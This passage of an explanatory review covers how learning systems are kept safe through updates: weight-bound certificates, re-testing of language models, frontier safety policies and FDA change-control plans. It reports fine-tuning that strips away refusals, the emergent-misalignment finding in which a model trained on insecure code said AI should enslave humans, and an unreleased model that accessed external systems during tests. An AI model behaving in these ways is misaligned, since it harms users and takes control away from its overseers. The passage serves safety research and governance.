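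Training can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as the weights stay inside T. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and may range from 0.45 to 0.58. If training would move it to 0.63, the software sets it to 0.58 and continues. If the network has learned several tasks, its weights must stay in the region where all the tasks' boxes overlap, which shrinks with each new task.

The guarantee covers an average that the software estimates from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability, as with a Seldonian test. In the experiments, φ was the error rate on an earlier task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image recognition, hate-speech detection and adapting a model to more languages, and report that it performed as well as or better than methods without guarantees.

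*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the same approach for reinforcement learning. An engineer marks each action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. The software then finds a box of weights within which the agent's preferred action is never marked. The agent can learn a new task inside that box without becoming unsafe on the old one. The paper tests this on two small grid worlds, where an agent trained with a common method that only discourages large changes to important weights could lose its safe behaviour.

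The definition covers only the next step, so no policy can meet it if there is a state where every action risks a violation. The water tank used to illustrate shielding has such a state, when it holds 99 litres and a valve that opened a second ago must stay open. No box exists in that case. An engineer would have to exclude such states or mark the earlier actions that lead to them as unsafe. This is easy for a grid world, but in general it requires the calculation that a shield's software performs.

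Anisimov and colleagues believe theirs is the first certificate on a policy's weights that protects an old task while the agent adapts to a new one. In 2000, Kretchmar also confined a learning controller's weights to boxes, but these guaranteed stability on the task the controller was currently learning, so the claim may be correct as worded. Their discussion of related work covers shielding, Lyapunov methods and the survey by García and Fernández, but mentions neither Kretchmar nor Gordon.

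### Why developers re-test language models

The largest network in the IVAN experiments had 9,508 neurons. Large language models have billions of weights, and the bounds these proofs rely on get looser with every layer.

Apart from their size, language models are hard to verify because the property being checked must be precise. "The steering command stays between two limits" is easy to write as an inequality, but nobody has a formula that picks out the texts that would help someone build a weapon. Whether a text is harmful may also depend on who is asking and what the model said earlier. If the model works as an agent, the proof would also have to describe the websites, files and other programs that the effects of its actions depend on.

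Checks on language model agents therefore tend to cover what an agent has just done. In *VReAct* (2026), a component separate from the model checks each piece of the model's work, and the agent cannot ignore the result. After a fixed number of rejections, the system stops and reports where it failed. *VReAct* claims no formal guarantee, because each check covers one execution, not all possible ones. In the terms used for earlier systems, such a check is closer to a run-time guard than to a proof about a plan.

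To find out whether an update has made a model less safe, developers test it again on a sample of prompts. If it gives no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million similar conversations. This upper limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Developers can easily repeat an old test, but they have no equivalent of Gordon's list of affected states for identifying which other prompts an update could have affected.

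### Further training can undo safe behaviour

Reviewing earlier research, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that fine-tuning erodes many of the safeguards developers add during training, even when the people doing it have no bad intentions. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents, and it then complied with most harmful requests. When they instead used ordinary instruction data with nothing harmful in it, the share of harmful requests the model complied with still rose, from roughly 5 per cent to over 30.

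Jan Betley and colleagues found an effect in 2025 that they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. On eight of these questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model almost never did. They chose the eight questions to bring out the effect, so 20 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary use.

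In two control experiments, models did not change in this way. The first trained them on secure code. The second trained them on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have made the difference.

This is a problem for incremental re-testing, because an engineer who knew the training data consisted of code would sensibly re-test the model's code and miss the change in its answers about humans and AI.

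The size of an update is no better guide. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with a "rank-1 adapter", about the simplest kind of update that fine-tuning methods use. They also produced it in models with as few as half a billion weights, and their training data included bad medical advice. OpenAI researchers reported in the same year that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore a misaligned model. However, somebody has to notice the problem first, and the repaired model needs testing too.

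### When developers must assess a model again

Since 2023 leading AI companies have published frontier safety policies describing how they will keep the risks of their most capable models acceptable. METR, a research organisation that tests such models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists the usual times for evaluation as before deployment, during training and after deployment.

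A policy also has to define which changes are large enough to require a new assessment. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for one when a model had become notably more capable, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Rules like this are based on capability gains, so they would probably not trigger an assessment after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which makes a model less safe without making it more capable.

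OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It applies to models that the company has released and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, to some that it uses only internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities, or if connecting the model to new systems increases the risk, which can happen even when its weights stay the same.

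Assessing a model before release is too late if it does damage during training. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal tests. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, and in September it proposed safety cases for training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for a training run has to cover a system that will change while the case is in force. It can rely on the sandbox and the monitoring, which training should not change, but evidence about the model's behaviour may be out of date within days.

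### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with this problem for longer. A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again, which would make frequent retraining impractical. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan for AI software should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

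For a program that looks for tumours in scans, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 90 per cent of the tumours in a fixed test set. The manufacturer may then release a retrained version that finds 92 per cent, but the plan does not cover a version that finds 88 per cent or the use of the program for a different disease.

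Like a safe learning operator, the plan requires the difficult judgement before the change, and any change not on its list goes back to the full procedure. But the FDA approves a way of making and testing changes, and each new version still has to pass its test. A safe learning operator needs no such test, so the scheme is closer to the other half of Gordon's method, re-checking after each change. The FDA's check is also statistical, so a program could pass while doing worse on a group of patients that the test set barely includes.

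*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a technical way to enforce such a list. A developer would prove to an auditor, without revealing the weights, that a released model differs from a trusted one only by an approved kind of update. The approved kinds limit the total size of the change, the number of weights changed, or the update's rank, a measure of its complexity. This could expose tampering that exceeds those limits. But the proof doesn't show how the update affects behaviour, and the rank-1 adapters that produced emergent misalignment would satisfy even the strictest useful limit on rank. Gordon could approve deletions by their form because she had proved what deletions do to an automaton, but no such theorem connects the form of an update to its effect on a language model's behaviour.

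### A return to small, readable controllers

Some researchers now avoid the difficulty by putting important decisions into a short list of rules that people can read and software can check. Garrone (2026), in *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision*, treats an agent's controller as a finite set of symbolic rules. When a diagnostic test finds a fault, the system makes a predefined type of edit, either adding a rule, deleting one, or changing which rule takes priority. It then runs the edited controller in simulations that were not used for the repair, and rejects the edit if the results violate a threshold or a guardrail.

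The experiments used a simplified business that has to manage its stock with limited money, and they had three kinds of outcome:

- When the fault came from a lack of resources, no single edit could repair it.
- Some edits partly repaired a fault but broke a threshold or guardrail, so the system rejected them.
- When Garrone removed a rule that smoothed out orders, the orders began to swing widely, and a single edit repaired this.

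The cycle of making a small change, checking it, and accepting or rejecting it is very similar to Gordon's, and the repairs are a modest version of what she left to future research. It is unclear whether Garrone drew on her work. The check is weaker than hers because a set of simulations covers only some of the controller's possible runs.

The smoothing rule also shows that her list of safe steps does not apply to rule lists. Unlike a transition in an automaton, a rule in a list may restrain other rules, and deleting such a rule allows behaviour that was impossible before. To use her theorem, a designer would first have to translate the rules into an automaton and see how the edit changes the automaton.

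A model checker could replace the simulations where the rules and their environment are simple enough. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a language model writes the rule lists and PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, verifies them. A check that doesn't finish within 15 minutes counts as a failure. The system freezes the lists before deploying them, so learning cannot invalidate the result, but any later revision would need a new check.
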